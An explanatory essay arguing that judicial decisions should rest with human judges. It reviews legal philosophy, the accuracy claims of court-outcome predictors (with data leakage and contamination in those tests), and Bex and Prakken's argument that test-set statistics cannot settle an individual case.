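# Why judicial decisions should stay with human judges and not be deferred to, or checked against, machine predictions

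## What judges do, what outcome predictors do, and the claim at issue

Legal judgment prediction is the attempt to forecast by computer how a court will decide a case. A program that does this is called an *outcome predictor*. It takes the text of a case, or a list of its features, and predicts the court's final decision. The idea is older than modern artificial intelligence. Eliot's (2020) survey of the field, *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning*, includes among its earliest examples a 1957 study in which Fred Kort used a numerical formula to predict US Supreme Court decisions from facts the justices had stressed in their opinions.

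Litigants and their lawyers can use such forecasts to decide whether to sue, settle or appeal. Some researchers want judges to consult forecasts too, and a few want software to take over the judging. Others hold that judges should neither let a prediction decide a case nor check a draft decision against one, because judges must decide independently, on the law, and answer for the result.

### The judge's task

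*The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the judge's role with the lawyer's. A lawyer serves a client by making a legal claim, an argument that the law supports the result the client wants. A judge works for the state and owes the public a correct and fair decision. Trials generally have two stages. In the first, each side presents its version of the facts, and the judge, or sometimes a jury in common law countries, decides which version is correct from documents, witnesses and other evidence. In the second, the judge hears arguments about what the law is and how it fits those facts, then applies it and explains the decision. The judge may rule only on the violations the parties have alleged. A party who thinks the judgment is wrong can appeal to a higher court, which typically takes the facts as settled and reconsiders the legal arguments.

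Both stages call for judgment. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) point out in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that facts often emerge only during litigation. Each side refines its account in reply to the other's, witnesses change their accounts at a hearing, and the court keeps only the facts that bear on the legal rules it considers relevant. The statement of facts in a finished judgment is therefore partly a product of the judging.

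Applying the law can also require a choice. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard illustration in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but whether it covers a child's electric toy car is unclear, because whoever made the rule never considered the question. Hart called this feature of rules their "open texture". A judge in such a case has to decide whether it resembles the plain cases closely enough in the respects that matter for the rule's purpose. In common law countries such as England, the United States and India, that choice binds judges in later cases with similar facts. In civil law countries such as France, Germany and Japan, judges rely mainly on statutes, and earlier decisions carry weight but are not binding.

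However much discretion the rules leave, a judge must give a *legal justification*, meaning reasons based on the facts found and the law that applies to them. Bex and Prakken (2020), in *The legal prediction industry*, use an example to show how this differs from a statistical explanation. Suppose a criminal judge thinks it relevant that a defendant would lose his job by going to prison. Employment correlates with where people live, so a program that learned from past sentences would find a link between address and imprisonment. Even if that link is real, it does not justify a sentence. A judge could not acceptably tell one defendant that he is going to prison because he lives in the Bronx, while his accomplice from the Upper East Side receives a conditional sentence.

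### Judicial independence

*Judicial independence* is a judge's freedom to decide on law and evidence without pressure from government, parties, court superiors or colleagues. The usual international reference is the Bangalore Principles, a code of judicial conduct. According to UNODC's *The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct* (2018), the UN Economic and Social Council recognised the code in 2006 as a further development of the UN's 1985 principles on the subject. Under the code, a judge must be independent of the parties and of society at large, must be free from inappropriate influence by the executive and the legislature, and must also appear so to a reasonable observer. A separate clause requires independence from colleagues in decisions the judge must make alone.

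The clause on colleagues matters most for prediction software. A court president who tells a judge beforehand how to rule is interfering, whereas an appeal court that overturns a judgment does so afterwards, in public and with reasons. An outcome predictor condenses what other judges have decided, so a court that requires its judges to follow the predictions, or to explain each departure from them, may be using software to put pressure from colleagues on them. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, addressed the wider subject in a report to the UN, *Independence of judges and lawyers* (2025). According to a summary by the International Association of Judges, she treats access to a human judge as essential to judicial independence.

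### How outcome predictors work

Most outcome predictors are programs trained on many past cases and their outcomes. The program fits a statistical relation between the features of a case and its result. Developers then run it on a *test set*, past cases withheld from training, and count how often its predictions match the courts' decisions. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, sort the programs into three types by the information they use.

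Some predictors work from legally relevant factors. The best-known research, by Kevin Ashley and his students, concerns American disputes over trade secrets. People read each case and mark which factors are present, such as whether the information gave a competitive advantage, whether anyone signed a non-disclosure agreement, or whether a competitor could have worked out the product from public information. The program relates these factors to the results of earlier cases, and the best version predicted 92% of outcomes correctly. It can also produce explanations in terms a lawyer would recognise, for example that the plaintiff should win because plaintiffs with the same advantage won before, even where the product could be copied. This method takes a great deal of manual work, and Bex and Prakken observe that marking the factors is already a form of legal interpretation.

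Other programs use metadata, meaning facts about a case that have nothing to do with its merits. Daniel Katz and colleagues built one for the US Supreme Court in 2017, using information such as the kind of case, its date and the lower court it came from. Eliot reports that it correctly predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 case outcomes between 1816 and 2015, using only data available before each decision. Bex and Prakken give a deliberately simplified example of an explanation drawn from such a program: the court will uphold the lower court because it usually does so in economic cases under this chief justice. A political scientist might find this explanation interesting, but a judge could not write it in a judgment.

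The remaining type works from text, looking for combinations of words that go with one outcome or the other. Bex and Prakken take their examples from programs that predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. In one such program, the word combinations that most strongly indicated a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights were "district prosecution office", "the district prosecutor" and "the first applicant", which Bex and Prakken call "legally not very informative". The output can still seem like legal reasoning because the input describes legal matters.

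A *risk assessment tool* instead estimates a fact that bears on a decision, such as the chance that a defendant will reoffend, and leaves the decision itself open. Bex and Prakken call these tools "algorithmic experts" and include among them AERIUS, a Dutch system that estimates nitrogen emissions for environmental permits. They do not object in principle to courts using such tools, provided the judge has enough insight into their quality, since courts already hear human experts on similar questions. Researchers can also check estimates of reoffending against whether people reoffend, at least for those the courts release. They can check an outcome predictor only against what judges decided, so a correct prediction of a legally mistaken judgment counts as a success.

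### Three ways for a prediction to enter a decision

Valvoda and colleagues describe several proposals for replacing judges with predictions. In the most ambitious, a system with enough data would answer any legal question instantly, and litigants could not directly contest the result. In a softer version, a few human policymakers would set goals, such as cutting traffic accidents by 40%, and software would write and apply rules to meet them. A more cautious scheme would automate only the lowest courts and keep human judges for appeals.

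A judge can also receive a prediction as advice before deciding, read it along with the file, and remain free to depart from it. *Deferring* to the prediction means adopting the predicted outcome as the decision or giving it weight as a reason. A judge who gives the predicted outcome weight is deferring even if they don't follow the prediction in every case.

Finally, a judge can use the prediction for *checking a draft*, which means comparing it with a decision already reached and, if the two differ, reconsidering the decision or explaining the difference. This can be a private habit or an official duty. In a 2024 lecture, *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?*, Prakken recalled a Dutch judge who said in 2018 that judges would soon have to explain why they deviated from an algorithm's prediction, and that those who deviated too often would "have a problem".

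### The claim

Medvedeva and McBride say that judges should do none of these things in a 2023 paper that is mainly about experimental method. The paper's chief finding is that most research on "predicting" judgments uses text that exists only once the court has decided. In a passage about who might use prediction systems, they cite a 2015 essay by David Golumbia, a scholar of digital culture, and write that "responsibility for judging should rest with humans, not with machines". They say that judges should be independent, base their decisions on law and not defer to machines. Citing Bex and Prakken, they add that judges should not use the systems to make decisions, and that nobody should allow or compel a judge to assess a proposed decision against a prediction.

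The passage states a view and leaves the arguments to the works it cites. It contains three principles (human responsibility, decision on law, and independence) and two prohibitions (judges should not defer to predictions or check drafts against them), but some principles support the prohibitions better than others. Human responsibility rules out replacing the judge, but on its own it is a weak reason against deferring, because a judge who copies a prediction and signs the judgment is still formally answerable for it. The duty to decide on law is a stronger reason. If a prediction is not a legal reason, a judge who gives it weight is deciding partly on something other than law, even when nobody has applied any pressure.

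The ban on checking draft decisions against predictions is the hardest part of the claim to defend. A judge who checks has already decided on legal grounds, and may treat a mismatch only as a reason to reread the file. If rereading reveals a legal error, the corrected decision rests on law as fully as the first was meant to. Forbidding even this requires a further premise. It could be that a prediction gives too little information about the individual case to justify a second look, which Bex and Prakken's argument about reference classes is meant to establish. Or it could be that checking ends up pressuring judges to conform to the predictions, an argument from judicial independence that is strongest where checking is compulsory.

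Medvedeva and McBride's wording is also broader than the position of Bex and Prakken, whom they cite. Bex and Prakken hold that judges deciding individual cases should not use predictors that cannot explain their predictions in legal terms. They would allow judges to use programs that can, if the judge considers the legal explanation and ignores both the prediction's statistical record and the fact that a program made it.

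### Holmes, Hart and law as prediction

One well-known theory of law seems to undercut this claim. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, argued that the object of legal study is prediction. People pay lawyers because courts command the force of the state, and they want to know when that force will be used against them. Holmes asked his audience to look at law as a "bad man" would, someone indifferent to morality who wants only to stay out of prison and keep his money. Such a man wants to know what the courts are likely to do and has no interest in axioms or deductions. Holmes agreed with him, and defined the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this view, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make a person suffer for doing or omitting certain things. Holmes expected the future of legal study to belong to "the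 man of statistics".

If law is nothing more than this, an accurate outcome predictor's predictions are statements of the law, and a judge who defers to them is still deciding according to law.

Hart objected that the theory fails for the person who has to decide. He made the point in a 1959 review of the Danish philosopher Alf Ross, who had analysed statements about valid law as predictions of judges' behaviour and feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy* recounts Hart's reply that even if a citizen or lawyer who calls a rule valid is making a prediction, a judge who says the same thing is not "predicting his own or others' behaviour". The judge is recognising the rule as a standard to follow. The legal philosopher John Finnis quotes Hart as writing that such a statement is "not a prophecy of but part of the reason for his decision". Under the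 prediction theory, a judge who asks what the law requires can only be asking "What am I going to decide?", which gives no guidance to a judge who has not yet decided.

In his chapter on rule-scepticism, Hart argues that we can often predict court decisions because judges treat legal rules as standards, just as we can predict that chess players will move the bishop diagonally because they accept a rule that requires it. Hart also compares the judge to the official scorer of a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but the scorer still has a scoring rule to apply and can get it wrong. If the rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion".

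Ross answered that Hart had misread him, because he had been analysing the statements of legal scholars, who describe the law from outside. Holmes can be defended in a similar way, because he was talking about how lawyers learn to advise clients. When he turned to judges in the same lecture, he said they had a duty to weigh "considerations of social advantage", which is different from forecasting their own rulings.

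The American Legal Realists, a twentieth-century school, pose a harder challenge. They argued that in most cases that reach a court, the legal reasons do not determine a single result, and that other considerations, such as a judge's sense of fairness, explain the outcome. If they are right, "deciding on law" often means choosing among several results that the law permits. This weakens the view that judges simply apply rules, but it does not support deferring to machine predictions, because a program trained on such decisions would reproduce both the legal and the non-legal influences on earlier judges without distinguishing them.

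Hart's objection is also limited, because it shows that a judge cannot treat a prediction of the judge's own decision as the law, but not that a judge learns nothing from a forecast of what *other* judges would do with the same case. Bex and Prakken concede that judges have always looked at how their colleagues decide similar cases, and with good reason, since like cases should end alike. This practice rests on the assumption that a result most colleagues would reach is presumably the right one. Bex and Prakken call that assumption "at best defeasible", but a defeasible presumption can still be useful. Its usefulness to a judge depends on whether a program's output shows what colleagues would decide in the case at hand.

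## Predictors of the European Court of Human Rights: what their accuracy figures measure

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. It is convenient for research on outcome predictors because it publishes its judgments online with the same sections in the same order, and on each complaint it finds either a violation or no violation. Medvedeva and McBride counted at least 27 papers that try to predict its decisions, one of which reports 98% accuracy. Whether that figure shows that a program can predict what judges would decide in a new case depends on which documents the researchers gave the program when they tested it.

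### From text to prediction

In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues presented the first systematic attempt to predict this court's decisions from text alone. They collected 584 cases in English: 250 on torture and inhuman treatment (Article 3 of the Convention), 80 on fair trial (Article 6) and 254 on private and family life (Article 8). For each article they chose equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so random guessing would be right half the time.

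Their program splits each case into its standard sections and removes the section that announces the result. It then deletes very common words and counts *n-grams*, which here are runs of one to four consecutive words. It keeps the 2,000 most frequent n-grams and ignores grammar, so each case becomes a list of 2,000 frequencies. The researchers also grouped n-grams that tend to occur in the same cases into 30 "topics", which give a shorter description of each case.

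Aletras and colleagues then used the lists and the court's decisions to train a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting items into two classes. Training gives every n-gram or topic a weight, positive if it points towards a violation and negative if it points away from one. To predict a new case, the program multiplies each frequency by its weight, adds up the results, and predicts a violation if the total is above a fixed threshold. They trained the program on nine tenths of the cases and tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times with a different tenth held back.

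The best version was right 79% of the time on average. It combined the topics with the "Circumstances" section of the judgment, where the court recounts the events behind the complaint. That section alone gave about 76% accuracy. The legal arguments section gave 62%, partly because many of the cases had no such section. Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for the legal realists' view that judges in hard cases respond mainly to the facts and less to legal rules.

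### How the outcome gets into the input

The "Circumstances" section is part of the finished judgment, so the court writes it knowing the result. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the wording might be "tailor-made to fit a specific preferred outcome". They used the section because they had no access to the parties' applications and briefs. They gave three reasons to think the problem was limited: the court mostly relies on facts that national courts have already established, it has to appear impartial and so is unlikely to leave out crucial events, and the parties rarely dispute its account of the facts.

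Those are good reasons to think the stated facts are true, but a true account can still be selective. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) gives an example from cases about a state's "positive obligations", its duties to actively protect people's rights. The court may highlight what the national authorities failed to do when it finds a violation, and their efforts to bring national law into line with the Convention when it finds none. A program that counts words can pick up this difference in emphasis without assessing whether the authorities did enough. In *The Law and NLP* (2023), Mahari, Stammbach and colleagues make the same criticism of judgment prediction in general, because judges typically write the narrative in their opinions with an outcome in mind.

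Machine learning researchers call this flaw *data leakage*, which means that information about the answer gets into the input. Testing on held-out cases does not reveal it, because those cases contain the same hints as the training cases. Leakage also weakens the argument for legal realism. If judges choose which facts to stress after they have decided, the facts section will match the outcome closely even when they decided strictly on the law.

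The 2016 data also had a more obvious leak. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, by Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, reports that the input still included passages in which the court's own arguments referred to the outcome. A team at the University of Groningen removed the court's arguments, extended the method to nine articles of the Convention and reached an average accuracy of 75%. The test still used text from finished judgments and mixed old and recent cases. When the team trained on earlier cases and tested on later ones, average accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%, with the lowest figure for a ten-year gap.

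### JURI SAYS

The Groningen researchers then turned to documents written before the judgment. When the court wants a government to answer an application, it sends the government questions and a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them. It publishes these documents, known as communicated cases, often years before it rules. *JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a public website that predicts decisions from them. The website's database held 4,929 communicated cases with their outcomes.

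Every month the system downloads the new documents, trains a fresh model on everything except the latest month, and predicts that month's decisions. The court has already ruled by then, but its rulings in those cases are not in the model's training data or input. The system also trains on facts sections from judgments in other cases, which doesn't inflate the score because the test uses only communicated cases. The website shows each prediction beside the actual decision and highlights the sentences that most influenced the prediction. Medvedeva and colleagues reported 75% accuracy, and the University of Groningen's *Computer predicts court decisions* (2020), which announced the launch, gave 73% for the previous year.

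These are real forecasts, but they depend on communicated cases, documents that the court writes for only about 15–20% of applications. A communicated case gives only the applicant's side, and its questions already put the complaint in legal terms. In a Hungarian case from 2014, the court asked whether "cramped prison conditions" had subjected the applicants to inhuman or degrading treatment in breach of Article 3. An applicant deciding whether to complain would have no such document to give the program.

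### The same cases before and after judgment

In 2021 Medvedeva and colleagues measured how much the choice of document matters. They prepared two versions of each case in a single set, one with the facts section of the final judgment and one with the communicated case. They trained and tested three programs on each version: a support vector machine and two early language models, H-BERT and LEGAL-BERT, which take account of the words around each word.

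The researchers scored the programs mainly by F1, which combines two kinds of success. Suppose a court decides ten cases and finds a violation in six. A program predicts "violation" five times and is right in four of them. Its *precision* for violations is 4 out of 5, or 0.80, and its *recall*, the share of real violations it found, is 4 out of 6, or 0.67. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum:

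F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67) ≈ 0.73

The same calculation for "no violation" gives a precision of 3 out of 5, a recall of 3 out of 4 and an F1 of 0.67. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, is 0.70. A program that always answered "violation" would be right in six cases out of ten, but its F1 for "no violation" would be zero and its macro F1 only about 0.38. Macro F1 therefore gives a low score to a program that always predicts the more common outcome.

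The table gives macro F1 for two of the programs by the year of the decisions they had to predict.

| Test year | Support vector machine, facts from judgments | Support vector machine, communicated cases | H-BERT, facts from judgments | H-BERT, communicated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
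| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The figures that Medvedeva and McBride later quoted, 0.92 and 0.64, are H-BERT's for 2019, the year with the widest gap. In plain accuracy, H-BERT got about 8% of that year's 540 cases wrong given the facts from the judgment, and about 35% given the communicated case. The gap was smaller but still clear in the three earlier years. It disappeared in 2020 because the scores on finished judgments fell sharply. The researchers looked for a cause in the length of the cases, their vocabulary and the countries involved, and found none.

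Even the lower scores can overstate how well the programs predict. In the 2019 test the court found a violation in 311 of the 540 cases, so always answering "violation" would have been right 58% of the time, against 67% for the best forecasting program. In 2020 the same rule would have scored 67%, and all three forecasting programs did worse, at 60% to 65%. They were at some disadvantage here because the researchers had trained them on equal numbers of violation and non-violation cases.

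Medvedeva and colleagues checked whether judgments gave higher scores simply because their facts sections are longer, about 2,000 words on average against 1,800. Shortening them made almost no difference to the support vector machine's score, which suggests that the way the court words the facts reflects its ruling. But the judgment's account of the facts is also more complete, because by then the court has heard the government's side. The experiment does not separate the effects of slanted wording and better information, and both probably contribute to the gap. In either case, the higher score does not show how well anyone could have predicted the decision beforehand.

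The result also matters if a judge checks a draft judgment by feeding its facts section into a program trained on finished judgments. The judge would already have chosen and arranged those facts to support a conclusion, and the program might do little more than detect that conclusion. A matching prediction would then be poor evidence that other judges would decide the same way.

### Identifying, categorising and forecasting

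In machine learning, a program "predicts" a label whenever it assigns one to an item it has not seen, even if the event happened years ago, and this usage misleads lawyers. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2022) therefore proposes three terms. *Outcome identification* means finding the result in a text that states it, which is useful for sorting a large archive. *Outcome-based judgement categorisation* means working out the result from other parts of a finished judgment, which can help researchers see which facts tend to go with which decisions. *Outcome forecasting* means predicting the result from material that existed before the decision. A litigant or a judge could learn something about an undecided case only from forecasting.

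Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers published between 2014 and August 2023 and found that only 12 tested their programs on data that were suitable by this standard. Another three might qualify, but their data were private. The 12 papers, seven of which used text, covered nine courts and reported scores between 56% and 79%. Elsewhere in the field, scores above 90% were common, including 99% for French courts.

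Among text-based systems with suitable data, only JURI SAYS exceeded 70% accuracy, reaching 75%. A program that used plaintiffs' claims reached 67%, and one that used complaints reached 61%. A system that predicted the outcomes of German tax appeals from the decisions under appeal had an F1 score of 0.57. These figures come from different courts and measures, so they don't form a ranking, but all are far below the scores on finished judgments.

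People who prepare the input can also give away part of the answer. Medvedeva and colleagues describe a study of complaints against American lawyers, in which programs had to predict whether the bar association would investigate. Using the text of the complaint, the best program reached an F1 score of 0.52. Adding codes that the association's staff had assigned to the allegations raised the score to 0.70, but the staff had already done some of the legal assessment when they assigned those codes. The same problem affects predictors that rely on people to mark legal factors.

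### Language models and newer results

The programs in the 2021 comparison were small by current standards, so today's language models could score higher, but high scores from newer systems need the same scrutiny. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, used language models to extract features from 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. Other machine learning models then predicted the result from those features. A general model reached an F1 of 82.63%, and the best model trained on a single judge's rulings reached 92.85%. Because the features come from finished rulings, this is categorisation, and the scores do not show how well the same method would forecast.

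Language models also create a new source of leakage. In *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) discuss *contamination*, where the test material was already in a model's training data. They cite an informal test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 solved easy programming problems published before its training data ended but failed on newer ones. Similarly, a language model given a case communicated in 2015 could repeat the outcome of the 2019 judgment from its training data, even though the input predates that judgment.

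Medvedeva and McBride recommend a test that avoids both problems, which is to collect data on pending cases, predict their outcomes, and compare the predictions with the court's eventual rulings. A high score on old cases cannot replace this test. Neither Zambrano's result nor the earlier ones show that models can forecast pending cases as accurately as they classify finished judgments.

Better models may narrow the gap without removing it, because some of the information that decides a case, such as the government's reply, doesn't exist when the court communicates the case. Hearings could give researchers both sides' arguments before the judgment, though for few cases. *LaCour!* (2023), a project on the arguments made at the Strasbourg court's hearings, notes that the court records public hearings in roughly 30 cases a year.

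### Accuracy without the merits

A program can also forecast decisions properly without analysing the law. The main example is the US Supreme Court predictor of Katz and colleagues, which is about 70% accurate. It takes its metadata from a database in which legal experts have coded about 240 variables for each case, and it combines the predictions of many decision trees, which are simple chains of yes-or-no questions that the program builds partly at random. Because it uses only variables that are in principle available before the decision, it avoids the kind of leakage found in Strasbourg research. It had no account of the parties' arguments, yet it was about as accurate as the better programs that work from descriptions of the dispute.

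The Groningen team gave a program only the surnames of the judges hearing each Strasbourg case, and it predicted the outcome correctly 65% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. A program can therefore beat chance by a fair margin without any information about what happened to the applicant. This doesn't prove that particular judges favour particular outcomes, since different panels may receive different kinds of case.

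Text-based programs can use similar shortcuts. Medvedeva and colleagues chose to keep country names in their data because some states violate certain rights often, which helps a forecast. They accepted that someone building a system to make decisions might want to remove such information. A lawyer estimating a client's chances can reasonably consider the respondent state's record, but a judge who treated that record as a general sign of guilt would be deciding the case partly on other people's complaints. An accuracy figure does not distinguish a program that relies on such facts from one that tracks the legal merits.

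### Judges as black boxes

Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, object to the view of judging behind this research. Their main target is the 2016 study by Aletras and colleagues. They call the approach a "jurisprudence of behaviorism", after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour as a response to stimuli. They argue that it treats a judge as a black box that turns inputs such as briefs into outputs such as rulings. The programs predict rulings in the way that forecasters can predict a storm's path from records of past storms, without understanding the atmosphere. They take no account of what a legal argument means or whether it is a good one.

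Pasquale and Cashwell argue that judges have to explain important decisions, and that people can question judges and rebuke them for discrimination. They are answering a defense sometimes made of opaque software, that human judges are no more transparent. They quote a Wisconsin assistant attorney general who said of a judge's head that "it's a black box, too". Even if the stated reasons are not always the real ones, as the legal realists would suspect, written reasons give the losing party something to contest on appeal, which a list of weighted n-grams does not.

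They also object that "predicting" a decision from the facts section of the same judgment is like predicting whether a judge had cereal yesterday from a nutritional analysis of what was on the plate at breakfast. The selection of cases also favours the realist conclusion, because the data leave out applications rejected on largely procedural grounds. The court rejects most applications this way, and in those cases a legal rule settled the matter whatever the facts.

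They also object, less convincingly, that the 79% may rest on chance correlations, like the one between margarine consumption and the divorce rate in Maine. A correlation that arose by chance in the training cases would be unlikely to recur in the cases held back for testing, and the program did well on those. Some of its topics also matched established case law. For instance, it associated long prison sentences with findings of no violation under Article 3, and failures to enforce national judgments with violations of Article 6. These regularities are compatible with Hart's view that decisions are often predictable because judges follow rules.

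The black-box objection is stronger when a court acts on the predictions. Aletras and colleagues proposed that the court use a predictor to prioritize applications where a violation seems very likely, which might reduce its long delays. Pasquale and Cashwell point out that one of the most predictive topics for Article 8 included the words "son", "body", "result" and "russian". A system that sorted cases by such words might put complaints about sons ahead of complaints about daughters, or Russians ahead of Poles, for no legal reason. An applicant placed lower in the order would wait longer because of how earlier cases turned out, and would have no reasoning to challenge.

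Software that checks for a specific mistake avoids much of this difficulty. Kapoor and colleagues describe a tool at the US Social Security Administration that flags benefit denials that fail to address one of the claimant's medical claims. The tool needs only the claim and the decision, and an official can confirm the error by reading them. An outcome predictor's disagreement with a judge does not identify an error of this kind. Kapoor and colleagues would let lawyers use a well-tested predictor to find common faults in their briefs, but they say such systems should not make decisions or give final recommendations to the decision-maker.

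## The proposal that software check a judge's draft, and Bex and Prakken's answer

Some researchers would have software warn people when the decision they are about to make differs from its prediction. The idea comes from business management. In the *Harvard Business Review* article *Onboarding AI*, Babic, Chen and colleagues (2020) advise companies to introduce artificial intelligence in four phases, much as they would train a new employee. The software starts as an assistant that sorts data and suggests the choice an employee is most likely to make. It then becomes a monitor, later a coach that gives feedback on the employee's habits, and finally a "teammate" in a network of people and machines. Bex and Prakken's 2021 paper starts from a sentence about the monitor.

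### A monitor for tired decision-makers

The monitor learns from a person's past decisions to forecast what that person would decide in a new situation "absent lapses in rationality", in the wording that Bex and Prakken quote. BusinessDay's *A better way to onboard AI*, a newspaper version of the article, explains that the monitor flags a choice that doesn't fit the person's history. This helps most where people make many decisions and may be tired or distracted. Babic and colleagues accept that the monitor is not always right, and want companies to set rules on when an employee should follow it and when to refer the matter to a superior.

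The article is about companies, but its second author, the economist Daniel Chen, has adapted the idea for judges. In *Can AI Improve Asylum Decision-Making?*, he starts with a "predicted self". A program trained on a judge's own past decisions, using only legally relevant features of the cases, offers its forecast as a default. If the judge departs from it, a second model estimates whether the departure is likely to be an error. This model also uses features that should not matter, such as the weather or the outcome of the previous case. If an error seems likely, the judge is nudged to pay more attention or take more time. At later stages, the judge could ask for explanations or see what the program predicts other judges would do. *Incremental AI* (Chen 2023) calls the warning system a "choice monitor" and adds that it would remind judges of their earlier choices in similar situations.

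A default that the judge sees before deciding is advice, so it carries the risks of deferring. The warning is closer to a check on a draft, and it could be useful because judges overlook documents and misread dates, especially when they have many cases and little time. It also leaves the decision with the judge, and may work better than a recommendation. In a case study for DIME, the World Bank's impact evaluation unit, Chen and Manuel Ramos Maqueda argue that judges may reject recommended decisions, or follow them selectively in ways that increase disparities between defendants.

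Chen also acknowledges the main danger, which is that the system would steer a judge off course when the judge has reliable information that the program lacks. As a remedy, he proposes a dialogue in which the software also learns from the judge.

A program trained on a judge's records cannot fully predict what the judge would decide "absent lapses in rationality", because the records don't mark which decisions were lapses. The forecast largely averages out lapses that are rare and random, but if a judge makes the same mistake regularly, the program learns it as part of the judge's normal pattern. Leaving out the weather and the previous case removes some bad influences, but it does not correct for a judge who consistently gives too much weight to a legally relevant fact.

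### From a test score to a decision probability

Bex and Prakken ask what a judge could learn from such a forecast. They are interested in any competent judge and not only in one judge's habits. On the view they examine, if a program has done well on its test set and now predicts a certain decision, then an arbitrary judge who thought about the case rationally would take that decision. No program is always right, so the claim has to be about a probability. They call it the *decision probability*, meaning how likely it is that any competent, rational judge who received the case would decide X, given that the program predicts X. They write it as

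Pr(X | "X")

where the vertical bar means "given" and "X" in quotation marks stands for the program's prediction of X.

Suppose a program predicts that the plaintiff will win in 100 test cases, and the plaintiff won 80 of them. The program's precision for that outcome is 80%, which seems to be the decision probability. Bex and Prakken do not insist on precision as the measure, because their objection applies to any figure based on a program's performance on a test set.

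Bex and Prakken mention in their 2020 article that more than 90% of the criminal cases that courts decide end in conviction. A program that always predicts "guilty" therefore has a precision above 90%, but no one would infer that each defendant has a 90% chance of conviction whatever the evidence. If this program checked judges' drafts, it would flag every acquittal and no convictions.

Even applying the program's test accuracy to future cases in general requires several assumptions. Judges must continue to decide on the same grounds, the mix of cases must stay the same, and the program must have made its correct predictions for the right reasons. Bex and Prakken point out that moral and political opinions change, that judges with different legal views take over a type of case, and that events change which cases reach the courts. A program can also learn a pattern peculiar to its training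 data. In Bex and Prakken's example, many of the training cases concern one state during a civil war, and the program wrongly learns that cases against that state usually succeed. The Groningen team's accuracy dropped when it predicted later Strasbourg cases from earlier ones, which suggests that such problems matter in practice.

### From many cases to one

Even if all these assumptions hold, the figure still describes a group of cases. Bex and Prakken draw on a distinction in the philosophy of probability between frequency-type probability, which is how often something happens in a series of cases, and belief-type probability, which is how believable a statement is and can apply to a single event. The judge needs a belief-type probability, but the test set gives a frequency-type one.

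The usual way to get from a frequency to a degree of belief is the *frequency principle*, which sets the degree of belief equal to the known frequency. This is reasonable for someone who knows nothing else relevant to the case. Bex and Prakken explain this with an urn in which 80% of the balls are red and 20% are blue. A person who knows only these proportions and takes a ball from the top should think it 80% likely to be red. If whoever filled the urn then reports putting in all the red balls first and all the blue ones afterwards, without shaking it, the proportions are the same, but it would be irrational to stick to 80%. Bex and Prakken suggest that 20% would be more rational. Taken literally, their example makes the chance of red close to zero, since the blue balls are on top, which strengthens their point.

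Prakken used a simpler example in his 2024 lecture. If 98% of Italians eat pasta at least once a week and Claudia is Italian, it seems 98% likely that she does too. But Claudia has a pasta allergy, so the figure does not apply to her.

Judges always know something like this about their cases. The test figure is a frequency for all cases with the same prediction. The judge, who has read the file and heard the parties, could also consider only those cases in which the main witness withdrew a statement, or in which the contract was never signed. Each class may have a different frequency. This is the *reference class problem*, and using a narrower class does not simply solve it. As *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on risk assessment tools in criminal justice, explains, each added feature leaves fewer people in the class, so the estimate becomes less certain. Bex and Prakken conclude that the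 judge needs a probability that takes account of everything the judge knows about the case, and has to reach it by thinking about the details of the case, as judges already do.

This is why they reject the idea that a good program's prediction is the "normal" decision, from which a judge may depart only by pointing to special circumstances. Suppose many cases are clear and many are hard, and the program always predicts the clear ones correctly but often gets the hard ones wrong, and cannot indicate which kind a new case is. Its prediction is then the normal decision only if the case is clear, and the judge has to study the case to find that out. After that, Bex and Prakken say, the judge "can just as well ignore the algorithmic prediction".

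### Narrower classes and the model's own probability

Bex and Prakken call it a fallacy to argue that the general figure is the best one available because there are often no statistics for a narrower class. A judge who keeps the 80% assumes, without grounds, that everything else in the file is irrelevant to the outcome. Where no known frequency covers the extra information, the judge has to form a belief from the information itself. They similarly reject the claim that beliefs are always less well founded than frequencies, because someone who knows how the balls went into the urn can form a belief that is better founded than the 80%.

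Developers could also measure how well the program does on particular types of case. Bex and Prakken think this is a good idea in theory. However, to choose the types, developers have to decide which differences between cases matter legally, so they are in effect building a model of legal reasons. Collections of legal cases are also fairly small, so each type may include too few cases to give reliable figures.

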